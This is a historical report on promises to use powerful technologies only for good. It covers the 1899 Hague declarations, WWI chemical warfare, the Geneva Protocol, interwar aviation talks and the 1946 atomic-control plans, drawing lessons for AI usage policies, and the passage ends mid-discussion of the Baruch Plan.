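# Promises to use powerful technologies only for good: the historical record and its lessons for governing AI

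## What a beneficial-use pledge is

A beneficial-use pledge is a public promise to use a technology only for peaceful or beneficial ends, or never to use it for a named harmful one. Governments, scientists, manufacturers and software firms have made such pledges since the nineteenth century. In 1899 several governments promised not to use projectiles built to spread poisonous gas, and in 1959 twelve states agreed to use Antarctica only for peaceful purposes. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) do something similar when they publish usage policies, which set out what customers may do with their models. Some of these promises have held for decades, while others failed within a few years.

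Beneficial-use pledges tend to concern dual-use technology, a term with a narrow meaning and a broad one. European Union export law uses the narrow meaning, which covers goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. According to EUR-Lex's summary, *Dual-use export controls*, the controlled items range from nuclear materials to lasers, marine equipment and computers. The broad meaning covers anything that people can use for either good or harm, military or not. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) describes AI as dual-use in both senses. It notes that software able to recognise a face and navigate could be used in an autonomous weapon, and that software able to generate text, images and audio could help someone impersonate another person online.

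Many earlier AI systems did one kind of task, such as classifying images or playing Go. A general-purpose model can draft a school lesson, repair a computer program or sort intelligence reports, and the customer, rather than the developer, decides which. A developer who promises that such a model will be used only for good is therefore mostly making a promise about other people's conduct.

### Hopes and undertakings

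An inventor who predicts that a new weapon will make war unthinkable has not promised anything. The prediction may turn out to be wrong, but the inventor cannot break it, because it doesn't limit what anyone does.

Real statements are often harder to classify. The International Court of Justice (1974) had to interpret a series of public statements by French officials when New Zealand sued France over atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. On 8 June 1974 the French president's office announced that France would be "in a position" to move its tests underground after the summer series, which described an ability but did not commit France to doing so. Two days later the French embassy in Wellington wrote that the coming atmospheric tests would be the last "in the normal course of events". New Zealand's government treated those words as an escape clause. In July the president told a press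 conference that he had made it clear that this round would be the last. In August the defence minister said only that the government had done its best to make it so. In October he said twice that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975, and he agreed when a questioner remarked that he had not added the qualifying phrase. The judges concluded that any proviso the phrase had implied no longer applied.

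Under the rule the judges set out, a public declaration binds a state if the state intends to be bound. An official can make the declaration in writing or in speech, and it can bind the state even if no other government replies or gives anything in return. But not every such declaration creates an obligation, and the judges said that those limiting a state's freedom of action should be read narrowly.

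That rule applies to states, and a second test, taken from research on election promises, is more useful for companies and scientists. *The fulfillment of parties' election pledges* (Thomson, 2016) counts a commitment as a pledge only if it is detailed enough for a researcher to check afterwards. A company's statement that it wants AI to benefit humanity fails this test, but a statement that it will not sell AI for choosing military targets could pass if the company defines what counts as choosing a target. In this report, a statement therefore counts as a pledge if the speaker accepts a limit on their own conduct, or on that of the people they supply, in terms that an outsider could check. Many famous statements are borderline cases, and their vagueness turns out to matter later.

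### Who promises, and what stands behind the promise

The worth of a promise depends partly on what its maker controls. An inventor controls a design, and perhaps a patent, until others can copy the idea. A scientist can refuse to join a project or keep a result unpublished, although a colleague elsewhere may do the same work. A state commands its own armed forces and can legislate for everyone on its territory. Suppliers control goods only until delivery, so they attach supplier conditions, which limit how the goods they sell or donate may be used. A company can set rules for its own business, but its managers can usually change them.

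An AI developer that sells access to a model can keep monitoring how customers use it and can cut them off. The developer gives up that control when it releases an open-weight model, because anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model without the developer's involvement.

A beneficial-use pledge is backed by reputation, contract, law, inspection or some mixture of them. Reputation is the weakest and most common of these. A maker who breaks the pledge loses trust only if people notice and care. A contract gives a named party the right to sue or to stop deliveries. Law lets courts and regulators act, including against people who never agreed to anything. Inspection makes a breach more likely to be discovered, while the other three determine its consequences.

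Suppliers often combine several of these. An EU exporter who applies for authorisation to ship a listed dual-use item must tell the authorities who will use it, in which country and for what, and must keep records for five years. Nuclear exporters go further by requiring checks by an international agency. The 2022 safeguards glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes the guidelines of the Zangger Committee, a group of exporting states that first met in 1971. Its members agreed on a list of materials and equipment whose export to states without nuclear weapons requires IAEA safeguards, the accounting and inspection measures the agency uses to check for misuse of nuclear material.

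### Limits on use, possession and purpose

A pledge about use lets whoever makes it keep the technology. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons but lets states hold tear gas and use it for domestic law enforcement, according to *What is a Chemical Weapon?* by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty. States must declare which types of tear gas they hold and may not use any of it as a method of warfare.

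A limit on possession is stricter than a limit on use. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 prohibits members without nuclear weapons from acquiring them, so a member that builds one breaks the treaty even if it never uses it.

Neither approach works well for something like chlorine, which industry needs and armies have used to kill. For toxic chemicals in general, the Chemical Weapons Convention therefore uses a purpose-based ban, which forbids an item according to the purpose for which someone holds it. Treaty lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Under Article II, a toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a purpose that the treaty permits. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement, and military activities that do not depend on a chemical's toxic properties as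 a method of warfare. The types and quantities must also fit the stated purpose. A waterworks may keep chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but the same chlorine is a chemical weapon if an army keeps it to gas enemy troops, even if none has been loaded into shells.

The treaty lists chemicals to direct inspections, but its ban is not limited to them. *What is a chemical weapon?*, an article on the disarmament website The Trench, explains that the ban should also cover toxic chemicals that nobody has developed yet.

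A maker who has promised only not to use something can break the promise almost at once, because they already have it. A maker who has given up possession must first build or buy it, which takes time, and others might notice. A purpose-based ban suits things that society will not give up, but whether someone has broken it depends on what they intended. Inspectors cannot measure intention, so the condition about quantities helps by giving them a stockpile to measure.

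### Diversion and verification

Diversion means moving material, equipment or knowledge from a permitted use to a forbidden one. Fuel tax provides an everyday example. In the United States, diesel for road vehicles is taxed, but diesel for other uses is not, nor is heating oil, which works just as well in an engine. Buyers of the cheaper, untaxed fuel were required to keep it off the road, but many did not. From October 1993, federal rules required suppliers to add red dye to untaxed diesel at the point of distribution. This made enforcement much cheaper, because inspectors could tell taxed from untaxed fuel by colour.

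Marion and Muehlegger (2008), in *Measuring Illegal Activity and the Effects of Regulatory Innovation*, found that diesel sales rose 26 per cent after the dye was introduced, while heating oil sales fell by a similar amount. The effect was larger in states with higher fuel taxes, where evading the tax had saved more money. They also found that heating oil sales followed the weather more closely after the dye was introduced, which makes sense if much of the oil sold before then was not used for heating.

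The dye did not end the cheating. In a working paper, Marion and Muehlegger (2007) reported that sales of kerosene and jet fuel, two undyed substitutes, rose after the change. In Britain, where tractor fuel is also red, criminals learned to remove the dye and sold the fuel to drivers. Time (2011) reported that one dye-removal plant in Northern Ireland cost an estimated £6 million a year in lost tax.

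Checking fuel tanks is a simple form of verification, which a panel of government experts reporting to the United Nations (2007) described as collecting, collating and analysing information to judge whether a party is complying with its undertaking. The dye worked because it created distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell a forbidden use from a permitted one (in arms control, a military use from a civilian one). Many dual-use technologies have very little of it. The panel warned that where states buy or develop dual-use items, a violation may be impossible to detect, or impossible to confirm as illicit even when inspectors see the activity.

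Nuclear inspectors have had to decide what counts as diversion. The IAEA's 2001 glossary described it, for states with comprehensive safeguards, as the undeclared removal of declared material from a safeguarded facility. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, argues that this was too narrow, because a state could avoid a finding of diversion by never declaring its material. He defines diversion as use for a forbidden purpose, whether or not the material leaves a facility. The 2022 glossary also starts from use for forbidden purposes.

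Diversion is also hard to prove. Inspectors are unlikely to find a finished bomb, so the standard safeguards agreement covers the diversion of material to weapons "or for purposes unknown". Carlson argues that the agency's governing board should still find diversion only if the evidence makes it more likely than not, and should seriously examine any reasonable explanation the state offers.

### Five outcomes

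Every case in the following sections ends in one or more of five outcomes.

| Outcome | What happens | What outsiders can see at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The maker stays within the limit | No departure, though a hidden one may surface later |
| Secretly broken | The maker does the forbidden thing while still professing the pledge | Nothing, unless an inspector, an insider or a reporter finds it |
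| Reinterpreted | The maker keeps the wording and claims that new conduct falls outside it | The conduct, and an argument about what the words mean |
| Openly withdrawn | The maker announces that the limit no longer applies | The announcement, sometimes well before any change in conduct |
| Bypassed | Someone who never made the pledge does the forbidden thing | The harm, with the original pledge still intact |

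Reinterpretation is the hardest to judge because the parties often disagree about what the plain reading is. The word "peaceful" has caused a good deal of this disagreement. Carlson notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a state without nuclear weapons to take nuclear material out of standard safeguards to power naval vessels, after informing the IAEA and making an arrangement with it. This is a military use, but it does not breach the treaty. The fair way to judge such a case is to start with the wording and what the parties understood by it when they agreed, and only then look at the conduct.

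A pledge can also have several outcomes in turn. For example, its maker may stretch its meaning for some years and then withdraw it. Withdrawal need not be wrong if the terms allow it, and it gives other people warning. When a pledge is bypassed, nobody has broken a promise, but people may still be harmed.

### The selection problem

People remember broken promises better than kept ones. Election promises show how large the distortion can be, because political scientists have counted them. Royed, Thomson and colleagues (2017), the published version of the study behind the checkability test above, followed more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries and found that many governing parties were highly likely to fulfil theirs. *Trust and citizens' evaluations of promise keeping* (Thomson and Brandenburg, 2018) summarises this research, putting the share of pledges at least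 partly fulfilled at well above 50 per cent in general and above 80 per cent for some single-party governments. Yet in most countries most citizens believe that parties break their promises. *Do politicians break their promises once in government?*, in The Conversation, reports one explanation, which is that people react more strongly to bad news (negativity bias) and so remember broken pledges.

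A hypothetical example shows how this distorts a list of historical failures. Suppose people made 100 pledges about dangerous technologies and broke 20 of them. Historians then wrote up four in five of the broken pledges and one in ten of the kept ones. Their readers would find 16 broken pledges and 8 kept ones, and would conclude that two in three pledges are broken, when the true figure is one in five. To correct for this, readers would need to know how many pledges of each kind the historians left out, and for pledges about technology, nobody knows. Election researchers can start from party manifestos, which list promises in advance, but no comparable list exists for promises about explosives, reactors or AI models.

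There are errors in the other direction too. A secret breach that nobody has discovered counts as a kept promise. By June 2022, according to Carlson, the IAEA had reported six states for non-compliance with safeguards, beginning with Iraq in 1991, but six is the number of findings and the number of violations could be higher. Some pledges also survive because nobody ever wanted to do the forbidden thing, and these say little about whether promises restrain anyone. (Why pledges fail when the temptation is real is a question for a later section.)

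The cases that follow were therefore chosen deliberately rather than sampled. For each one, surviving records give the wording of the pledge or hope and enough of the later conduct to assign an outcome. The cases were also chosen to vary in who made the promise, what backed it, and whether it held. This selection favours famous technologies and governments with open archives, and it probably leaves out many successes that drew little attention.

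Such a set of cases can support comparisons. If two pledges covered similar technologies and only the one backed by inspectors held, that is some evidence that inspection helps, whatever the overall failure rate. A single well-documented secret breach under inspection would show that inspection is not always enough. But the share of these cases that ended badly mostly reflects how they came to be on the list, so it can't be used to estimate how likely the next promise is to fail.

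## Explosives, poison gas and aircraft, 1867 to 1939

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867, and mining and railway companies soon bought it to break rock. He also sold explosives to armies, and he hoped that better weapons would make war too destructive to fight. "My factories may well put an end to war before your congresses," he told the peace campaigner Bertha von Suttner, in a letter that Evan Andrews of the History website dates to 1890. *Bertha von Suttner*, a biography on the Nobel Prize website, records that he also wrote to her in January 1893 about a peace prize he wanted to found. His will later established the prize.

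Richard Gatling, who invented a hand-cranked machine gun during the American Civil War, said he had hoped instead to reduce the need for soldiers. In a letter that American Heritage quotes, he recalled watching troops leave Indianapolis in 1861 and seeing the wounded, sick and dead come back. Most of the dead had died of illness. He thought a gun that let one man do the work of a hundred would mostly remove the need for large armies. He wrote the letter twelve years after the war, when he had a product to defend, so it is weak evidence of what he intended in 1861. In August 1877, according to a transcription on the blog Harry's Place (2013), his company was offering guns to an American railroad for use against rioters.

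Neither man promised any limit on what he would make, whom he would supply or how buyers would use the goods.

### The Hague declarations of 1899

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, governments adopted one declaration on gas and another on bombing from balloons.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes the gas declaration as *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*. In its main clause, the parties agree not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". The clause bans only use, so a government could still research, manufacture and stockpile gas shells. It covers only projectiles, so it doesn't ban gas released in other ways. It also arguably doesn't ban a shell that both spreads gas and scatters steel fragments, because such a shell has more than one purpose.

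Under the other clauses, the promise bound the parties only in wars among themselves, and it lapsed if a country outside the declaration joined either side. A party could leave by giving a year's notice. The text does not provide for inspections or penalties.

Germany, France and Belgium ratified the declaration in 1900 and Britain joined in 1907, according to the Dutch government's list of parties, Overheid.nl's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the use of projectiles*. The United States never joined. Its naval delegate, Captain Alfred Thayer Mahan, had argued that future weapons might prove decisive without causing needless suffering, according to The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. The American absence mattered later because, under its own terms, the declaration stopped binding anyone in a war once a non-party joined the fighting. In the First World War, that happened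 by April 1917 at the latest, when the United States entered.

The same conference adopted general rules for land warfare, which were worded more broadly. Article 23 banned poison, poisoned arms and weapons that cause superfluous injury. These bans were older than the conference. A note reprinted in lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases, 1899* describes the gas declaration as applying existing customary rules to one weapon.

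The balloon declaration, *Declaration (IV,1)* in the ICRC's collection, had nearly the opposite design, with broad wording but a term of only five years. It prohibited launching projectiles or explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature", which would cover aeroplanes that nobody had yet flown. It expired in September 1905, by which time flight had become much more promising.

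In 1907 a second Hague conference renewed the ban until the close of a third. Russia had suggested the original ban in 1898 but now stayed out, along with France, Germany, Italy and Japan. Austria-Hungary signed but did not ratify. Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify. In a note reprinted in lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907*, the editors Schindler and Toman attribute the other powers' reluctance to progress in aviation between the two conferences. The third conference never met, so the 1907 declaration is still formally in force.

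The 1907 declaration had little effect. In 1911 an Italian pilot dropped small bombs on Ottoman positions in Libya, which historians usually count as the first bombing from an aeroplane. Italy had not signed the declaration, and the Ottoman Empire had signed without ratifying, according to Overheid.nl's *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons*. Most of the great powers had kept the first ban while bombing from the air was impractical, then declined to renew it once such bombing looked useful. Delegates in 1907 did secure one lasting change by adding the words "by whatever means" to the rule against bombarding undefended towns, so that it would also cover attack from the air.

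### Chlorine at Ypres

On 22 April 1915, German troops near the Belgian town of Ypres released 150 tons of chlorine from 5,730 cylinders along about six kilometres of front, and the wind carried the gas into French and British trenches. It reportedly killed about 1,000 people and injured about 5,000 (Bretislav Friedrich and Jeremiah James, in Friedrich, Hoffmann et al., *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare*, 2017).

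The 1899 declaration covered only projectiles, so the attack, which released gas from cylinders, fell outside its wording. Friedrich and James attribute the choice of cylinders to a shortage of ammunition rather than an attempt to get around the law. The chemist Fritz Haber, who had proposed chlorine, would have preferred to fire it in artillery shells but accepted cylinders because of the shortage.

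German writers offered several legal defences after the war. Miloš Vec, a legal historian, collects them in another chapter of the same volume:

- The declaration did not apply. German lawyers also relied on the phrase "sole object" to defend later gas shells, arguing that the shells scattered fragments too, or that their main purpose was to disable the enemy rather than to spread gas.
- Gas was not "poison" within the meaning of Article 23, and it did not cause unnecessary suffering.
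- France had used gas first, so Germany was entitled to retaliate.
- Germany faced an emergency that international law recognised as an excuse.

The argument about France had some basis. French troops had fired tear-gas rifle grenades from August 1914, though to little effect, according to 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare*. But Germany had fired shells containing irritants at British troops in October 1914 and at Russian troops the following January. Retaliation is also an awkward defence for anyone who denies that a rule applies, because a reprisal is by definition an otherwise unlawful act committed in response to an earlier one. Vec makes this point and adds that modern scholars reject the claim that Germany acted in self-protection.

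Lawyers outside Germany disagreed about whether the German gas attacks were lawful. In 1915 the English professor Coleman Philippson called them unlawful under the 1899 declaration. T. J. Lawrence, also British, thought that chlorine violated Article 23 but that some other gases should be judged less harshly. Antoine Pillet, a French professor, wrote in 1918 that the ban on poison covered only solids and liquids, and that rules made for older weapons should not govern the new attacks. The German lawyer Albrecht Mendelssohn-Bartholdy rejected the reprisal argument in 1927 but conceded that ambiguous rules had left many loopholes.

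The older ban on poison is a better basis for condemning the attack than the 1899 gas declaration, which refers to "projectiles", a word that is hard to apply to chlorine drifting from a cylinder. But pre-war support for applying the ban to gas is thin. Vec found that most commentators before 1914 associated it with poisoned wells, food and weapons, although the French professor Frantz Despagnet compared poisoning air to poisoning water in 1905. Germany's conduct is best described as reinterpreting the gas declaration and probably breaking the ban on poison.

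Other governments did little to defend either rule. They rarely protested officially on legal grounds, and Allied armies began using gas themselves. When the ICRC appealed to all sides in February 1918 to stop using gas, the Allies called their own use a reprisal. By then gas, like shelling, was a routine part of life for frontline soldiers.

### Fertilizer and explosives from the same plant

Haber greatly influenced both farming and war, and he had made no promise about either. Before 1914 he worked out how to make ammonia by combining nitrogen from the air with hydrogen, and the chemists Carl Bosch and Alwin Mittasch developed this into an industrial process. Factories can turn ammonia into nitrogen fertilizer or oxidise it to nitric acid, which is needed to make explosives.

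Germany had imported natural nitrates from Chile for both fertilizer and explosives until the British blockade stopped the shipments. Within months of the start of trench warfare, the army faced a munitions crisis. Haber helped arrange the contracts and large plants that replaced Chilean nitrates with synthetic ones. Friedrich and James report that historians commonly believe the German army would otherwise have run out of munitions in 1915. Much of the world's food still depends on fertilizer made by the same process.

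A ban on gas weapons would not have applied to this plant. An inspector there could have learned little about how the ammonia would be used, because it was the same whichever customer received it. Someone would have had to follow it into the nitric acid works and the shell factories to tell the uses apart.

Military technology also moved into civilian use. Margit Szöllösi-Janze, Haber's biographer, writes in the volume on chemical warfare that his teams used their experience with poison gas to kill pests in mills and granaries during the war. Haber said in November 1918 that he wanted to turn the means of extermination into sources of prosperity. The Treaty of Versailles then barred Germany from making or importing poison gas, and during the 1920s Haber used genuine pest control work as cover for illegal military research.

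### The Geneva Protocol

The victors found it easier to ban gas for a defeated Germany than to limit it for themselves. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–1922, a subcommittee of experts concluded that nobody could supervise research into new gases, and that restricting manufacture was impossible because several war gases had large and growing peacetime uses. The only limit it considered practical was a ban on using gas against cities and other large groups of civilians, which would still have allowed armies to use gas against each other.

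According to The Trench, the American delegation overruled its own experts. Elihu Root, a former secretary of state, proposed a complete ban on using gas in war, borrowing language from the Treaty of Versailles. The conference accepted it, but the resulting treaty never came into force. The Canadian delegate, Sir Robert Borden, supported condemning gas but admitted that the rule would probably not stop countries from preparing to produce it.

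Three years later, governments met in Geneva to regulate the arms trade. When they discussed chemical weapons, delegates faced the same difficulty with ordinary industrial chemicals and again settled on a ban on use. The Geneva Protocol of June 1925 prohibits bacteriological warfare and the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and similar liquids, materials and devices. The ban omits the words "projectiles" and "sole object", so releasing chlorine from cylinders would clearly violate it. But governments could still make and store gas.

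Many governments narrowed the promise when they ratified it, including France in 1926, the Soviet Union in 1928 and Britain in 1930. They attached reservations, which are statements limiting what a state accepts in a treaty. They would observe the ban only towards other parties, and would no longer be bound towards an enemy if that enemy or its allies used gas. For these states, the Protocol became a promise not to use gas first against another party.

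A government that reserved the right to reply with gas had a reason to keep gas ready, and a neighbour could not tell from the stockpile whether it was meant for a first strike or for retaliation. But the reservations also gave each government a clear reason to expect retaliation if it used gas first.

### Ethiopia and the Second World War

Italy ratified the Geneva Protocol in 1928 without reservations. As an Italian invasion became likely in 1935, Ethiopia joined the older Hague agreements. Overheid.nl records its accession to the 1899 gas declaration on 9 August, about eight weeks before Italian troops crossed the border. Ethiopia joined the Geneva Protocol around the time the invasion began.

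From December 1935 Italian aircraft dropped mustard gas bombs in Ethiopia and later sprayed the liquid over soldiers, villagers and livestock. Mustard gas burns skin as well as lungs, so a mask alone gives little protection, and most Ethiopians had neither masks nor protective clothing. Foreign doctors working with Red Cross units treated the victims and reported what they saw. Italian officials at first denied using gas and later claimed a right to retaliate for Ethiopian atrocities. The Protocol gave Italy no such right, since Ethiopia had not used gas. The League of Nations had imposed limited economic sanctions over the invasion, but it did not stop the gas attacks, and it lifted the sanctions in July 1936.

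Three years later the same Protocol appeared to hold. In September 1939 Britain, France and Germany exchanged assurances that they would observe it. No army used gas as a regular weapon on European battlefields during the Second World War, although all the major powers had large stocks. This restraint applied only between armies, and in the same years Germany murdered people with poison gas in its extermination camps.

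Deterrence is the most common explanation. Winston Churchill announced in May 1942 that Britain would use gas against German cities if Germany used it against the Soviet Union. Germany had begun making nerve agents, which were far deadlier than anything the Allies possessed, but advisers told its leaders that the Allies probably had them too. The contrast with Ethiopia fits this account, as does Japan's repeated use of gas against Chinese forces, which could not reply in kind. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argues more generally that fear of reprisal, rather than international disapproval, restrains armies in wartime.

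Other historians give more weight to the norm, the shared belief that using gas was wrong whatever the enemy could do in return. British plans suggest that this norm might have given way in an emergency. In 1940 British commanders planned to spray mustard gas on the beaches if Germany invaded, and in 1944 Churchill asked his military chiefs to study using gas against German cities. But deterrence does not explain very well why the United States did not use gas in the Pacific, where Japan had little ability to retaliate by 1945. The United States had not ratified the Protocol, though President Roosevelt had publicly renounced first use in 1943.

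Gas may also not have been worth the trouble. It depended on the weather, and it could slow an attacker who had to cross contaminated ground. Trained troops with masks suffered fewer deaths than those first gassed at Ypres. Yet the Center for a New American Security points out that forcing an enemy to fight in masks is useful in itself, because masks restrict vision and breathing and make soldiers shoot less accurately.

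Italy's use of gas in Ethiopia is consistent with both explanations for restraint in Europe, deterrence and the low military value of gas. Ethiopian troops had neither gas to retaliate with nor equipment to protect themselves, so gas would have been both safer to use and more effective against them than against British or German troops. The case does show that a signed promise was not enough to protect a weak country. Deterrence probably explains most of the restraint in Europe. The norm against gas may have strengthened that restraint indirectly, since officers who disliked gas had less reason to train with it or plan around it.

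### Airliners that could become bombers

Gas had at least one clear boundary, because an army either used it or did not. Governments found it harder to draw a line for aircraft because they did not want to give up flying. Experts at the Washington conference had already concluded that nobody could prohibit military aeroplanes or effectively limit their numbers.

The World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in February 1932, returned to the problem. According to The Trench, its draft treaty contained the first complete version of the purpose-based ban on toxic chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention later adopted. A purpose-based ban was less help with aviation, because an airline could own a hundred large aircraft for a genuine commercial purpose and an air force could take them over on the first day of a war.

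Germany made this worry concrete. The Treaty of Versailles had forbidden it to have an air force, but its large civil airline, Lufthansa, had trained pilots, mechanics and airfields. French officials feared that if all countries scrapped their bombers, the country with the most airliners would have the strongest bombing force.

France therefore proposed in February 1932 that civil air transport come under international control, with the heaviest aircraft reserved for the League of Nations. Some supporters wanted an international body to own and run the airlines, while others would have settled for licensing and inspection. International ownership would have dealt with the problem more directly, because a government planning an attack would have had to seize the aircraft first, and others would have noticed. But it would also have required governments to hand over a growing industry that carried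 their mail and linked their empires.

The German and American delegations opposed international ownership. Critics also doubted that airliners made good bombers, since they lacked bomb racks, defensive guns and the necessary performance. This objection was reasonable for a war between modern air forces, but weaker under full air disarmament, when the other side would have no bombers or fighters. As a compromise, a British draft convention of March 1933 proposed that a permanent commission work out how to abolish military aircraft, on condition that governments could also agree on effective supervision of civil aviation. Governments never reached that agreement. Germany left the conference in October 1933, and by the end of 1934 the negotiations had effectively collapsed.

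Lufthansa began flying passengers in the Junkers Ju 52 in 1932. In 1936 Germany sent Ju 52s to the Spanish Civil War, where German crews used a military version to carry troops and drop bombs.

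## Plans for peaceful atomic energy, 1945 to 1957

Proposals for international ownership of airliners failed in the 1930s, but the idea returned, this time for uranium, after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. That November the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for international control of atomic energy. They admitted in the same declaration that no system of safeguards could by itself stop an aggressive nation from making atomic weapons.

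In January 1946 the United Nations General Assembly's first resolution, *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems Raised*, set up a commission on atomic energy made up of Canada and the members of the Security Council. It asked the commission for proposals to share basic science, control atomic energy "to the extent necessary to ensure its use only for peaceful purposes", remove atomic weapons from national armaments, and protect states that complied against those that cheated.

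By voting for the resolution, governments called for a pledge but accepted no limits on their own conduct. The resolution also did not specify whether atomic bombs should be eliminated before or after the controls were working. Only the United States had any bombs, and the order of these steps became one of the main disputes.

### Why the American planners gave up on inspection

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) was the most detailed American plan and took about seven weeks to write. It is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state whose committee commissioned it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the five-member panel that wrote it. Lilienthal ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and sold electricity. Robert Oppenheimer had directed the laboratory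 that designed the bomb, and the other three members were executives from telephone, chemical and electrical companies.

The State Department's board of consultants began, as most people did, with the idea that nations would promise not to make bombs and inspectors would check, but it concluded unanimously in the 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report that this would fail. Part of the difficulty was technical, because the steps to a power station and to a bomb are much the same. A country mines uranium, then either concentrates the rare isotope uranium-235 or puts the uranium in a reactor, which turns some of it into plutonium. Either product can be used in a reactor or a weapon, so an inspector at a lawful plant would have to work out what its owner meant to do with the output.

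Inspectors would also need to know as much as the people they were inspecting, because nobody can look for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of, and a country that made a useful discovery would hide it. By one estimate, guarding a single uranium separation plant would take 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as accounts and instruments, and track where a country's scientists, and probably its students, were working. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report suggested that Americans would resent this as much as anyone would, and that able scientists were unlikely to take such a dreary job.

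The Acheson-Lilienthal Report gave most weight to rivalry. If two hostile countries both ran reactors, each would suspect the other of preparing to break its word, and that suspicion would give both a reason to start secret work. The report concluded that adding inspectors would not remove this fear.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed moving dangerous atomic work from nations to an international body. If only that body could lawfully mine uranium, anyone else who opened a mine would be breaking the rules, whatever they said the uranium was for. The report called this a "red light". Unlike a ban based on purpose, the rule would have let an inspector recognise a violation on sight.

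### What the international owner would do

The plan in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report could work only if dangerous activities could be distinguished from safe ones. The report cited physics as grounds for optimism, because every known way to produce large amounts of atomic energy started with uranium. Thorium could help, but only once a country had uranium too. The report classed as dangerous any activity that solved one of the main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235, and turning these into a weapon. This covered mining and refining, separation plants, plutonium-producing reactors and research on atomic explosives.

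The Acheson-Lilienthal Report would let nations and private firms keep the activities it classed as safe. Radioactive tracers for medicine and science were the most clearly safe, followed by research reactors too small to make useful amounts of plutonium. Large power reactors were less clearly safe, and would be allowed only if their fuel had been treated to make it unsuitable for bombs and someone supervised their design. That fuel would still have to come from dangerous plants under international control. Those plants would also generate electricity, so about half of all atomic power would stay in international hands.

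The new body, the Atomic Development Authority, would survey the world for uranium, own the mines and plants, lease fuel and license the safe reactors. It would do its own research on explosives so that no government could get ahead of it. Much of its inspection would happen during other work, such as when its engineers visited a licensed reactor to give advice. If it suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to an international court and ask for access.

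The Authority would have no army capable of stopping a government from seizing the plants on its territory. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed spreading plants and stockpiles between countries, so that a state that seized its share would gain no advantage over others that could do the same. This was a sensible precaution against a single country breaking the agreement, but if the arrangement collapsed, several countries that had never built a separation plant would have one.

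### The hope of unusable fuel

Denaturing the fuel meant mixing in another isotope of the same element. Isotopes of an element behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a thief could not remove the added one by ordinary chemistry. The report acknowledged that a country could still separate the isotopes in complex plants, and that future bomb designs might not require separation. But newspaper readers got the impression that scientists had found a way to make atomic fuel harmless.

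Within two weeks of publication, twelve scientists from the wartime bomb project, including Oppenheimer, tried to correct this. In their statement, included in the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), they estimated that building the separation plant and processing enough fuel for a significant number of bombs would take one to three years. They warned against counting on even one year if such a plant might already exist, and said that for some materials denaturing would only make the bomb weaker. They still expected denaturing to help somewhat within a wider system of control.

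Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the episode for lessons about later technologies, call the hope misguided and say that denaturing is not technically possible. That is fair for plutonium but too sweeping for uranium. Uranium with less than 20 per cent uranium-235 is not practical bomb material without further enrichment, and suppliers have used that limit ever since. But the plan suffered because plutonium could not be denatured. Large power reactors therefore counted as dangerous, and nations would have had to leave even more of the industry to the Authority.

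### Baruch, Gromyko and the question of who goes first

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American position to the UN commission. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Baruch said he would not be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report, and he changed it. His speech of 14 June 1946, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the Authority's control of dangerous plants but was less definite about who would own the mines. Its main addition was that states would agree in advance on penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants, and that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect an offender. Baruch argued that there would be no time for debate, since a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months.

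The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a draft treaty that banned making or using atomic weapons.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority owns or manages them | Governments keep them |
| American bombs | Production stops at some later stage | Production stops once controls and penalties are working | Destruction within three months of the treaty taking effect |
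| Violations | Other states see the warning and decide what to do | Agreed penalties, with no veto | Each state punishes offenders under its own law, and the veto stays |

In late July, Gromyko told a committee of the commission that nobody could reconcile producing atomic weapons with using atomic energy for peaceful purposes only (Papers Past, *Russian Plan for Control Convention*). His objection to the American position had some force, since the United States exploded a bomb under water at Bikini Atoll that same week. According to *Soviet's Proposal*, another Papers Past press report of the debate, the Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, answered the Soviet proposal by listing earlier bans that had failed, including the rules against poisoning wells and against certain explosive projectiles.

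Each side wanted the other to take the first large risk. The Soviet draft would have disarmed the United States before anyone had shown that inspection worked. Baruch's plan let the Americans go on making bombs while the Authority surveyed the world's uranium, including deposits the Soviet government kept secret. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, because the United States could have withdrawn after the survey having given up very little. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, condemned the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly.

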